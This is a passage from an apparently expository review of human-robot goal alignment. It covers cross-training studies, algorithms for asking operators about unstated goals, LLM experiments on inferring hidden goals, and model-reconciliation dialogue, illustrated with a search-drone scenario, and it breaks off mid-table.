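Suppose one screw is in place. The designers start with four imaginary observations of this state, in which the person places another screw three times and waits once. If the person then waits the next two times, the estimated probability of waiting rises from 1/4 to 3/6. Suppose the robot's reward in this state is 3 for holding back and 1 for drilling. If r is 5 and the person drills once during the swap, the reward for drilling rises to 6. Leaving later rewards aside, the robot will now drill as soon as the first screw is in place.

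The comparison group never swapped jobs. After each robot action, the person rated it good, neutral or bad, and Sarsa(λ), a common reinforcement learning method, used the ratings as rewards.

### What cross-training improved

After training, each participant chose what the robot should do at each stage of the task. The similarity score was the share of necessary drilling actions on which the robot's policy matched the participant's choice. It averaged 0.96 after cross-training and 0.75 after training by ratings (p < 0.01).

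Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person's next move, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible move. If the robot gives two moves equal chances, H is 1. If it gives them chances of 90 and 10 per cent, H is 0.47. The researchers averaged this over the states of the task, weighting each by how often it occurred. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, uncertainty fell significantly further with cross-training (p = 0.04).

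The participants then did the task with the physical robot. To make the groups comparable, Nikolaidis and Shah analysed the timing of only the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while Abbie was drilling. After cross-training, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds in the comparison group, an increase of 71 per cent. People waited 7.2 seconds for the robot instead of 10.2, a reduction of 29 per cent. The paper reports this reduction as 41 per cent, which New Atlas repeated, but 41 per cent is how much longer that group waited than the cross-trained group.

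People who had cross-trained also trusted the robot more. They gave the statement "Abbie is trustworthy" an average of 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.00 in the other group.

These are substantial differences for a short training session, but swapping jobs may not have caused them. A person who drills during the swap shows the robot the right action, while a "bad" rating only rules out what the robot just did, so the robot still has to find a better action. The two groups' robots also learned by different methods. To isolate the effect of swapping, the researchers would have needed a third group whose members demonstrated the drilling without the robot taking over their job.

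In comments quoted by New Atlas, Shah suggested that swapping works because the person learns what the robot can do and is likely to do next. The similarity score can't confirm this, because it would rise whether the robot learned the person's preference or the person came to prefer what the robot did. Nikolaidis and Shah did have some evidence about the person's side, because they had recorded preferences before training, and eight of the 36 participants changed theirs. Within the cross-trained group, the robot's final uncertainty about people who had changed their preference differed significantly from its uncertainty about those who hadn't. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) discuss using this kind of measure to notice human errors during the work in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*. A search drone could use a similar signal to decide when to ask whether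 its operator's priorities have changed.

The participants taught Abbie a sequence and a rhythm, which are part of the plan more than the goal. Everyone wanted the same outcome, three drilled screws. The survey included one statement about goals, that the participant and Abbie "were working towards mutually agreed upon goals", and the two groups' answers to it didn't differ significantly. A single survey question is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if cross-training improved coordination on a goal that nobody disputed.

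### Why an operator can't swap jobs with a drone

Swapping roles works in the drilling task because the person can do the robot's job, at least in a simulator. The robot learns by increasing its reward for an action the person has just performed, so both must be able to perform that action. This rules out actions such as hovering 60 metres above a trail, which a rescuer can't do. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which reviews cross-training and related methods, acknowledges that a robot may have difficulty learning a person's behaviour and preferences together when the two act simultaneously and have different sets of actions.

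The rescuer could fly the drone with a joystick, but the flight would reflect their piloting skill as well as their priorities. A rescuer who avoids a narrow canyon may think it is unimportant or may fear crashing. The drone would have just as much trouble doing the rescuer's job, which includes interpreting radio messages and judging what a break-up might mean for a missing hiker.

Cross-training is also harder to use on large tasks, because it changes the reward only for states that come up during training. The three-screw task has few states, so a person can cover the important ones in a few rounds. The search area at Brainard Lake had about 3,900 cells of 100 metres, and each could be searched or unsearched and clear or foggy. Demonstrating that one stretch of trail matters would teach the drone nothing about the next stretch. A reward function built from map features, like RINAO's, avoids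 this problem because its weight for trails applies to every trail.

A rescuer and a drone could instead swap decisions in a simulator. The rescuer would choose which area to search next while software handled the flying, and the drone would predict that choice. This would keep the mutual learning without requiring the rescuer to fly. But the drone would still have to infer from the rescuer's choices why an area mattered, and researchers face the same difficulty when they infer priorities from routes.

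Some projects use the term "cross-training" for training that doesn't involve swapping roles. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) uses it for sessions in which the engineers who built a group of inspection robots explain each robot's abilities to the other people involved. This can correct unrealistic expectations, but the robots learn nothing about what those people want.

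### Other ways to train together

The National Academies committee considered it an open question whether training methods from human teams, including cross-training, suit human-AI teams. It also discussed perturbation training, in which instructors disrupt a task so that the team has to adapt. This method has sometimes worked better than cross-training in human teams. It also seems better suited to teaching a mission's goals, since disagreements about them often stay hidden until something goes wrong.

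*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) is about another military practice, in which a team discusses a mission after it ends. According to the paper, the discussion comes afterward because teammates can't always communicate during a task, and careless communication often makes them perform worse. Such a review could reveal a disagreement about priorities in time for the next mission, but too late for the one that just ended.

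Measurement remains a weakness in this research. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study that compared all-human teams with teams that included one or two software agents. The mixed teams needed clear communication about goals, but the researchers couldn't evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could learn about the team's shared understanding. The survey also describes an urban search-and-rescue study in which sharing information and tasks aligned people's and robots' goals and expectations. However, it criticises the study for giving too little detail about its methods.

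### What an experiment on mission goals would have to vary

An experiment on goal alignment would have to vary only how well the robot's goals match the operator's. Researchers could ask rescuers to state their priorities for a search before they see any software. Each rescuer would then direct a drone that used either their own priorities or those of another rescuer in the study, chosen at random. If every rescuer's priorities appeared once in each group, neither group would have better priorities overall. The drones would need the same maps, sensors and planner, and the rescuers would need the same instructions.

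The researchers would also have to check that the groups differed in how closely human and robot agreed, since current interfaces recover an operator's priorities only roughly. One definition covered in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* treats two models as shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions. A rescuer and the drone's planner could both answer questions such as "If fog covers the trail, where should the drone go next?" But the review warns that such questions can make people think of things they hadn't considered. A rescuer who has just answered one about fog may start planning for fog, so the researchers should give the questions to only some participants.

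Half of the searches should go to plan, and the other half should include a surprise. If agreement on goals matters most when plans fail, the matched drones should do only slightly better in routine searches but clearly better after a surprise. The radio link should also fail in some searches, because an operator who can steer a drone may correct its mistaken priorities by hand.

Asking rescuers to predict the drone's next move would show whether any benefit came from agreement or only from predictability. Independent experts should also judge the results, since a rescuer may approve of a drone that shares their mistake. The study would need many more people than either laboratory experiment had. Researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups, roughly five times as many as in the spacecraft study, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation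 between the groups.

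## When the operator leaves part of the goal unsaid

An operator can give a sincere, clear instruction and still misstate the goal because they are wrong about the robot. People mention as much of a goal as they think necessary, and that depends on what they expect the robot to do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The person imagines the robot setting up a ladder, climbing it and fetching the good leaves. But this robot can't climb ladders, and the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. If it makes tea with those, it has done what the person asked, even though the person wanted tea made with the good leaves.

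Researchers often blame misstated goals on reward functions, which are hard to write. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore study robots whose goals are lists of facts to make true, which are easier to state. Misstated goals still occur, so a better way of entering goals won't be enough to prevent them.

### A photograph of a campsite

Suppose an operator wants images of a campsite and of the trail leading to it. The operator believes strong wind has closed the direct route, so the drone will have to fly along the trail with its camera running. The operator therefore says only "Photograph the campsite". But the wind has dropped, and the drone takes the direct route because it is shorter.

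| | What the operator expects | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Closed | Open |
| Stated goal | Campsite photographed | Campsite photographed |
| True goal | Campsite photographed, trail photographed | Not in its software |
| Plan | Fly to the trailhead; film the trail on the way to the campsite; photograph the campsite | Fly straight to the campsite; photograph the campsite |
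| Facts true at the end | Drone at campsite, campsite photographed, trail photographed | Drone at campsite, campsite photographed, direct route open |

The drone has followed the order and missed half the goal. The operator remembered the trail but saw no need to mention something that would happen anyway.

The drone could fix this by asking, "Do you also want images of the trail?" Once the operator says yes, the stated goal matches the true goal, and the only plan that achieves it follows the trail. If the drone instead asked, "Is the campsite all you need?", the operator would probably say yes, still assuming they would get the trail images too. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect such general questions to fail and recommend asking about a particular fact.

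The operator might also notice the problem if the drone reported that the wind had dropped, or if it displayed its route before launch. But a route check, like an army back-brief, would miss any later change.

### When a stated goal is misaligned

Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this kind of mistake into a formal definition. Let D^R be the robot's model of its actions, I^R the situation in which it starts, and T(π, I^R, D^R) the set of facts that are true after it carries out a sequence of actions π. The stated goal G^H is misaligned with the true goal G* if there is some π for which

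T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H, but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G*

The symbol ⊇ means "contains all of". The robot could achieve everything in the order without achieving everything the operator wants, as it would with the two-step plan at the campsite.

The definition covers every plan the robot could choose, whether or not it chooses it. If the drone chose the trail, the operator would get the right images, but the order would still be misaligned. Misalignment also depends on the robot and the conditions. If wind really had blocked the direct route, every plan that reached the campsite would also have photographed the trail, and the same order would have been aligned. An order that has worked for years can therefore become misaligned when the team buys a drone that can fly in stronger wind.

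This strict test treats one missing fact the same as ten, whereas reward-based measures can distinguish a small loss from a large one. Most short orders would probably fail it, so in practice a robot has to work out which omissions are worth asking about.

### Choosing the questions

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm starts from the plan that the operator expects the robot to follow. It simulates this plan in a model of the operator's beliefs about the robot, which gives a list of facts that the operator expects to be true at the end. The list should contain everything the operator wants, along with side effects that the operator doesn't care about. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

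1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If one plan achieves every fact on the list, the robot carries it out without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, the robot asks whether the operator needs a particular fact, starting with the one whose answer it expects to be most useful.
4. After a "no", it drops that fact and looks for a plan that achieves all the others. After a "yes", it checks that it can achieve all the facts the operator has confirmed so far. It continues until it finds a plan or establishes that the goal is impossible.

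In the campsite example, the drone can achieve everything on the list by flying along the trail, so it would do that without asking. This gives the operator the right images, but it would waste battery if the operator didn't care about the trail. The algorithm is designed to minimise questions, not flying time, so a designer worried about battery life might still want the drone to ask.

Suppose the operator also expects a thermal image of the campsite because the team's previous drone had a thermal camera. The new drone doesn't have one, so no plan achieves everything on the list. The drone asks whether the operator needs the thermal image. If not, it flies along the trail and photographs the campsite. If so, it reports that it can't meet the goal, and the operator can send a different drone.

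To decide what to ask, the algorithm estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β × |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π^H) is the number of steps in the operator's plan. C(π_f) is the number in the shortest plan that, in the operator's model, achieves both the stated goal and f. β, which was 1 in the tests, sets how much a difference in length lowers f's weight. Suppose the operator's plan has five steps, two of them a detour past a hut. If the shortest plan that includes a photograph of the hut also has five steps, the photograph gets a weight of exp(0), or 1. If the shortest plan that includes switching on the drone's lights has four steps, the lights get exp(−1), or 0.37. The detour suggests that the operator cares about the hut. The algorithm then combines these estimates with how much each answer would reveal about whether the robot can achieve the goal.

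The operator thinks the trail is the only way to the campsite, so the operator's plan contains no detour. The formula gives "trail photographed" a weight of 1, but it gives the same weight to "drone at campsite", which the operator doesn't want for its own sake. The formula is therefore least informative about goals that people leave out because they consider them unavoidable.

### Guarantees and test results

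If some plan achieves the true goal, the algorithm will find one, because in the worst case it asks about every fact on the list. This guarantee requires the algorithm to have an accurate model of the operator's beliefs and a copy of the plan the operator has in mind. Under those beliefs, the plan must achieve everything the operator wants, and the operator must answer every question correctly. A rescuer who has just been woken by an emergency message may not have a complete plan to share. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that the problem is at least as hard as ordinary planning, which no known method always solves quickly.

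They tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. For each, they removed one fact from the stated goal and altered the simulated person's model of the robot's actions. They ran the algorithm ten times and compared the number of questions with the number needed to ask about every unstated fact on the list.

| Domain | Possible questions per problem | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in each of the others |
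|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 to 8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21 to 26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| Rover | 42 to 69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

The algorithm's main success is that the robot asked nothing in 13 of the 25 problems, because it could achieve everything the person expected. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63 per cent of the possible questions. An operator running a search is unlikely to answer 29 questions about a single order.

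The tea example also suggests that the algorithm isn't very good at choosing which question to ask first. The robot only needs to find out whether the person cares about the ladder, but it asked 4.2 questions on average and as many as 8. If there were eight possible questions, a robot that asked them in random order would reach the right one after 4.5 questions on average.

### Goals that seem unavoidable

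*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on goals that people don't mention because they think the robot will achieve them however it does the task. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, and wants to see the centre on the way. The software's model includes the metro, which the tourist doesn't know about, and the software plans an underground route, so the tourist would miss seeing the centre.

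Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the software's, as is the trail in the campsite example. Their method treats such bottlenecks as possible unstated goals, instead of considering everything that would be true at the end of a plan. It also works when actions have uncertain results, and it requires only a set of beliefs the person might hold, not their exact beliefs or plan. But if that set is large, there may be many bottlenecks to ask about.

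The robot first asks about bottlenecks it can't reach, because it can't tell whether the task is possible until it knows whether the person needs them. Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with these questions minimises the expected cost of asking, if people answer correctly.

The method would miss some omissions. The person who wanted tea might know about the poor leaves and assume that nobody would use them. Since tea made with poor leaves is possible in that person's model, good leaves aren't a bottleneck, and the robot wouldn't ask about them.

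### Changing the surroundings instead of the instruction

Sometimes an operator can't answer questions, for example because the drone has lost its radio signal. Designers could instead change the robot's surroundings in advance, so that a short instruction is enough. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) proposes a way to find such changes. In its example, a person asks a robot to water some plants in a greenhouse, expecting it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose and sprays the hot lamps above the plants, causing the lamps to shatter and start a fire.

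Goal State Divergence is the set of facts on which the expected and actual results differ:

GSD = T(π^H, I^H, D^H) Δ T(π^R, I^R, D^R)

H is the person's expected plan and beliefs about the robot, and R is the robot's actual plan and model. Δ gives the facts that are in one set but not the other. At the campsite, these are "trail photographed" and "direct route open", so the divergence is two. Only the first is a problem for the operator, but the measure counts both equally.

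Designers usually don't know exactly which plan the operator expects. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest divergence across all pairs of plans that achieve the stated goal, one in the person's model and one in the robot's. If the campsite table lists every possible action, the operator always expects the trail route. The drone differs from that expectation by two facts if it flies directly and by one if it follows the trail, so the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is 1.

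An ordinary planner can find these bounds if the two models are combined into one problem. In that problem, the planner completes the person's plan, then the robot's, and then compares the results fact by fact. Putting a very high penalty on every matching fact gives the upper bound, because the solution with the lowest total penalty is then the one with the most differences. Penalizing mismatches instead gives the lower bound.

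The software then looks for the smallest set of changes that brings both bounds below chosen limits. At the campsite, adding a virtual fence across the direct route would be enough. This would make the operator's false belief true in practice, because the drone would have to follow the trail. Both bounds would fall to 0, and "Photograph the campsite" would be a sufficient order. However, the drone couldn't take the direct route in an emergency.

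In the greenhouse, moving the hose further away and putting the watering can within reach would make the can the easier choice, but Sikes (2025) points out in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* that the robot would still have a plan that used the hose. Only removing the hose or making it inaccessible rules out a fire. The bounds cover every possible plan, even one in which the robot turns ten circles on its way to the plants, so the guarantee is strong but can require bigger changes than a sensible robot would need.

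Companies already adapt buildings to robots. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, a 2021 paper, mentions that Amazon improved the performance of its warehouse robots by changing the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and redirecting air conditioning. Search teams can add virtual fences and choose launch sites, but they can't alter the terrain of a mountain valley before every mission.

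Sikes and colleagues' 2024 tests measured only computing time. On problems from the Elevator domain, their method found suitable changes in about 4 seconds, compared with 18 to 20 seconds for a program that tried possible changes one by one. In Blocksworld, their method took 72 to 118 seconds, while the other program took 387 to 454. Faster computation makes the approach more practical, but these tests don't show whether it would give people results closer to what they wanted.

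### Whether language models find the missing goals

A large language model might be able to recognise what an operator left out without a special algorithm. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* with 500 planning problems, 100 from each of five domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making sandwiches (Childsnack), delivering packages (Driverlog), operating planetary rovers (Rovers) and directing satellites (Satellite).

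Each problem had a true goal of two to six facts. The researchers removed one to five of these from the robot's version and added two to four false facts to the simulated person's picture of the starting situation. They kept only problems in which the false facts led the person to expect a shorter plan that wouldn't work in reality. The LLMs received a description of the possible actions, both versions of the starting situation, the robot's incomplete goal and the person's plan. A drone would normally know far less about its operator.

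In the first experiment, the researchers asked four open LLMs to list all of the person's goals. None asked a question. Llama and Mistral failed to finish most of the problems because of time limits or input length. Of the two that finished most of them, Qwen3.5-27B did better.

| Domain | All goals found | Hidden goals found | Cases wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 72% | 44% | 19% |
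| Childsnack | 74% | 52% | 24% |
| Driverlog | 82% | 66% | 39% |
| Rovers | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| Satellite | 74% | 55% | 12% |

To get a case completely right, the LLM had to name every goal the person had and add no others. The first column overstates the results because it includes goals that the researchers had already given to the LLM. On average, the robot's version contained about half of the true goal, so an LLM could score roughly 50 per cent by repeating that version.

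A robot can find most of an operator's unstated goals and still get most missions partly wrong, because a mission with several such goals gives it several chances to miss one. This mostly explains the gap between the share of hidden goals Qwen found and the share of cases it got wholly right. Rovers problems had about two hidden goals on average. If Qwen had a 75 per cent chance of finding each one independently, it would find both in 0.75², or 56 per cent, of cases. Satellite problems had about three, so a 55 per cent chance of finding each would give 0.55³, or 17 per cent. Qwen actually identified all the hidden goals without adding extra ones in 56 per cent of Rovers cases and 15 per cent of Satellite cases.

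The lack of questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked the LLMs "What do you think all of their goals could be?" and told them how to format their final answer. An LLM that answered was following its instructions. An operator who says "Photograph the campsite" hasn't asked for a guess about unstated goals, so an LLM might respond differently.

### What happened when the models asked

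In the second experiment, the researchers told three of the LLMs to ask questions. Mistral asked an average of six, Qwen four and Gemma two. In many of these questions, the LLM compared the person's plan with the robot's goal. For example, one LLM asked whether the person wanted an image of a certain target, since the plan included calibrating the camera for it. This is much like asking the operator about the trail.

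A version of DeepSeek, another LLM, answered for the person. The researchers then gave its answers to the original LLMs and asked them to list the goals again, using the same two wordings as in the first experiment. The table shows the percentage of cases that Gemma and Qwen got completely right with the first wording.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
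|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

With the first wording, Gemma's average across the domains rose from 18 to 24 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from Blocksworld. Qwen got worse in four of the five domains, and its average fell from 29 to 24 per cent. With the second wording, which said outright that the robot's goal was incomplete, Gemma improved in every domain and its average rose from 12 to 27 per cent. Qwen's average barely changed, from 23 to 24 per cent. Mistral finished enough problems for a comparison only in Blocksworld, where it improved from 3 per cent to 7 with the first wording and to 15 with the second. Small differences mean little, because the LLMs didn't always finish the same problems in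 both experiments.

Qwen's answers became worse partly because the model added goals that the person didn't have. With the first wording, the share of answers containing extra goals rose from 11 to 36 per cent. An invented goal could lead a drone to use battery power searching a place that nobody wanted searched.

DeepSeek, which simulated the operator, may have caused some of these errors. It received the true goals and the LLMs' questions, but not the robot's incomplete version of the goal. If an LLM asked whether there were any goals beyond the ones it already had, DeepSeek had no information about which ones those were, and it sometimes wrongly replied that there were no others. A real operator would at least know what order they had given. But DeepSeek also often listed the true goals in the exact notation the LLMs needed, which few operators could do, and the LLM then only had to copy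 the list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much useful information the LLMs could get from a real person.

The LLMs were also small, open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They were far less capable than the best models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a stronger LLM would do. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial LLMs.

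A stronger LLM would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the plans and answers, but it couldn't always infer the operator's full goal. The operator at the campsite believes there is only one way to get there, so they would expect the same plan whether or not they wanted images of the trail. If the drone has only that plan to go on, even an LLM that made no mistakes couldn't tell whether the operator wanted the images.

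## Correcting misunderstandings in conversation during a task

Asking questions before launch can't reveal every mismatch, because some arise only after the work begins. For example, fog may move in, or the operator may hear something on the radio and forget that the drone hasn't heard it. A human teammate would notice something odd, say so, and usually sort it out in a sentence or two. Researchers are trying to give robots the same ability, but so far their methods are better at correcting mistaken facts than mistaken goals.

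### How people establish that they understand each other

Grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other, through acknowledgments, questions and repetition. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 account, which much of this research cites, the listener has to show that they have understood what was said well enough for the purpose at hand. If a rescuer says "Take the upper trail", a nod may be enough, but a good listener who knows there are two upper trails asks, "The one above the lake?" The army's back-brief is a formal version of the same check.

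LLMs do less than people to correct misunderstandings in conversation. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which LLMs writing dialogue turns produced fewer grounding acts than humans and seemed to assume that everyone already agreed. They also cite work where LLMs cleared up ambiguous wording but missed deeper disagreements about the task. A drone with this weakness might ask which trail the operator means but fail to discover that the operator's goal no longer involves trails.

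An LLM can also commit a robot to work it can't do. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), 18 people worked with a real robot on jobs such as packing a gift box, and either side could propose who did which step. The paper's system completed 78 per cent of the tasks, compared with 28 per cent for an LLM that managed the dialogue alone. The LLM gave the robot steps it couldn't do, often failed to request help when it was needed, and tended to accept requests it couldn't fulfil. In simulation, the full system also did better than versions in which only the robot or only the person could start a conversation.

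A clear request for help can still fail if the listener is a novice. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested requests that LLMs wrote on a robot's behalf. Experts and novices received the same requests, but the experts' success rate was 16.4 percentage points higher. Experts also did better than novices with requests written by people, even though the researchers had told those writers what their listeners might not know.

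### When the robot assumes that it is right

Model reconciliation, the method behind Kambhampati's example of the blocked path, began as a way for robots to explain surprising plans. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model of the robot, after which the robot's best plan must also be the best plan in that model. In an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), the person doesn't know that the robot has to tuck in its hand before it moves. Adding that precondition to the person's model is enough to explain the plan.

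*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the method in a mock search of a damaged building. Twenty-seven people played a commander outside the building with an outdated map and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanations were corrections to the map, and people who asked for them overwhelmingly judged the route correctly.

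As in Kambhampati's example, the robot could instead take the route the commander expected. The study's averages show what this would cost.

| Route | Corrections to explain | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the commander expects | None | 16 |

Two or three short corrections therefore cut the route's cost by about two-thirds. But commanders still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map, so even a route that matched their expectations sometimes needed explaining.

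In a separate part of the study, 22 people took the robot's place and explained routes to a teammate. When the researchers asked them only to prove that the route was correct and the best one, most listed every difference between the two maps. When the researchers also asked them to give as little information as possible, most gave only the corrections needed for the proof. People seem to prefer short explanations when they have a reason to be brief.

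All of this assumes that the robot's model is right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states this assumption and adds that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have corrected it. The assumption is reasonable for debris in front of the robot's camera, but not for the mission's purpose, on which the operator is the authority. If a drone explains that its goal is to photograph the trail, the operator will understand its behaviour, but the drone may still be pursuing the wrong goal.

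### When either side may be wrong

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that one side starts with the correct model. In their scheme, the person and the robot each hold a set of facts and use it to predict what the other will do. The aim is to reduce the distance d between predicted and actual behaviour in both directions, which one can write as

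d(what the robot does, what the person predicts) + d(what the person does, what the robot predicts)

A dialogue starts when the person or the robot does something the other did not predict, or when the person interrupts. An LLM then looks for a fact that only one of them has. After the dialogue reveals this fact, the person restates it to confirm that both now have it.

Suppose the operator expects the drone to photograph the next four stretches of trail, but it photographs one and then plans three legs along the ridge. If d counts wrongly predicted steps, the first distance is 3. The drone predicted that the operator would send the ground team up the trail, but the operator is holding the team at the trailhead, so the second distance is 1.

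The operator interrupts to ask why the drone has left the trail. The LLM searches the drone's facts for one that explains both the turn and the operator's surprise, and finds that there is fog on the trail. The drone reports this, and the operator repeats it back. The operator then explains that the team is waiting for the drone to check the trail, which the drone did not know. The drone now predicts that the operator will send the team in on foot, and the operator now expects the drone to search the ridge. If both predictions are correct, the total falls from 4 to 0.

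Having the operator restate the fact is worth the few seconds it takes, because people can misjudge how well they understand something. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed people who used an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks, and found a notable mismatch between how well they understood the robot and how well they thought they did. An operator who only says "understood" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Even an operator who restates the fact correctly may not see what follows from it.

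A total of 0 doesn't guarantee that the goals match. The operator may want the ridge searched because the hiker could have climbed out of the fog, while the drone may be going there only because clear pictures earn it points. Each will predict the other correctly until the drone reaches a clear but empty snowfield and spends a long time photographing it. Moorman and colleagues include preferences and intentions among the things teammates need to understand, but the quantity they minimise measures only differences in behaviour. An operator and a drone with the same facts can still prioritise the waiting team and the ridge differently.

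Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment to test the scheme but report no results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any since. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system, built at the German Aerospace Center for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, an LLM checks whether the robot knows the object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether a precondition is missing. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it's closed, and the robot corrects its record.

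The researchers tested parts of the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct every time when the robot hadn't located an object, and 78.8 per cent of the time when a precondition was missing. Some of the mistakes came from names in the robot's software, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The LLM sometimes took this for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing preconditions to 92.4 per cent. Suggestions for fixing the problem, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were correct 78.1 per cent of the time.

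These are good results for a small, 24-billion-parameter LLM, but Besch and colleagues haven't yet run a user study. The system also tends to settle disagreements in the user's favour. If the user insists that a microwave is open, the robot records it as open, so a mistaken user can introduce errors into an accurate record. The researchers leave mismatched goals to future work.

*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with changing goals in settings where people can't talk, such as a construction site where machinery drowns out speech. In its cooking example, the robot is helping someone make a salad when the person picks up chocolate. The robot considers whether the person has changed their mind, then helps in ways that encourage them to act in a way that reveals the new goal. This worked better than a method that relied only on observation. However, the robot chose among at most 30 recipes,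 and an operator's new goal may not be on any list.

### Detecting a mismatch from what teammates say

Teammates can't correct a misunderstanding until someone notices it, so *Are you with me?* looks for signs of misunderstanding in what they say. Twenty pairs of people played four eight-minute levels of a video game, including a mountain search. The "spotter" was given written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, while the "photographer" had powerful binoculars but relied on the spotter's descriptions. An LLM used the transcripts to track each player's apparent beliefs, goals and commitments, and sorted the discrepancies into four categories.

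| Category | Meaning | In the search for the hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | Teammates believe opposite things | The operator thinks the ridge is clear, and the ground team thinks it is in fog |
| Omission | One teammate lacks something the other knows | The ground team doesn't know that the hiker's car is east of the lake |
| False belief | The known facts contradict the belief | The operator thinks the drone has searched a meadow that it missed |
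| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts the belief | A searcher thinks they heard a whistle |

The LLM found 1,447 discrepancies, or about 18 per level, and most were omissions. The design of the game made this likely, since each player had information the other lacked. Many omissions are harmless, and a drone that raised every one would soon frustrate its operator.

The average number of discrepancies in a pair's first three levels predicted the number in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. The paper acknowledges that this could simply mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. The evidence that discrepancies harm performance is even weaker, because it comes from comparing only two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5.

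In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, the same researchers, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), measured the accuracy of this kind of detection on older recordings in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher by voice. They had LLMs write down what each person seemed to believe and want after every remark in six dialogues. Two people who could also watch video of the search produced the reference version. Each LLM then listed the discrepancies between its version and the reference, and the researchers checked the lists for one dialogue by hand. They judged 87.6 per cent of the discrepancies listed by OpenAI's o3-mini to be correct, 79.1 per cent of those from Google's Gemma and 72.5 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

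These figures don't show how many discrepancies the LLMs missed. They also depend on whose version the LLM was checking. When Claude checked versions written by people who had only the transcript, 52.4 per cent of the discrepancies it listed were correct. All three LLMs are far behind those of late 2026, which would probably do better, but the task itself is part of the difficulty, since people without the video also made many mistakes. The LLMs' errors clustered around garbled speech and references to places, which search teams talk about constantly. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest giving the LLM a map, which a search drone would already have.

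### Showing the drone's reasoning on the ground

An operator might notice a mismatch sooner if they could see what the drone might do next. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, tested this with augmented reality, which adds computer images to a person's view of their surroundings. Nineteen people wearing headsets walked around a 9-by-5 grid of cardboard boxes, looking for four imaginary mines with the help of a simulated drone. The drone's sensor reported a mine in 10 per cent of checks on empty boxes and missed 1 per cent of mines, so the drone's advice could change as it took more readings.

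One display drew arrows along the path the drone recommended to the person. Another coloured each box by the drone's estimate of the chance that it held a mine. In the last round, people saw both displays.

| Display | Time to finish | Time per move | Average trust rank (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.6 s | 1.32 |
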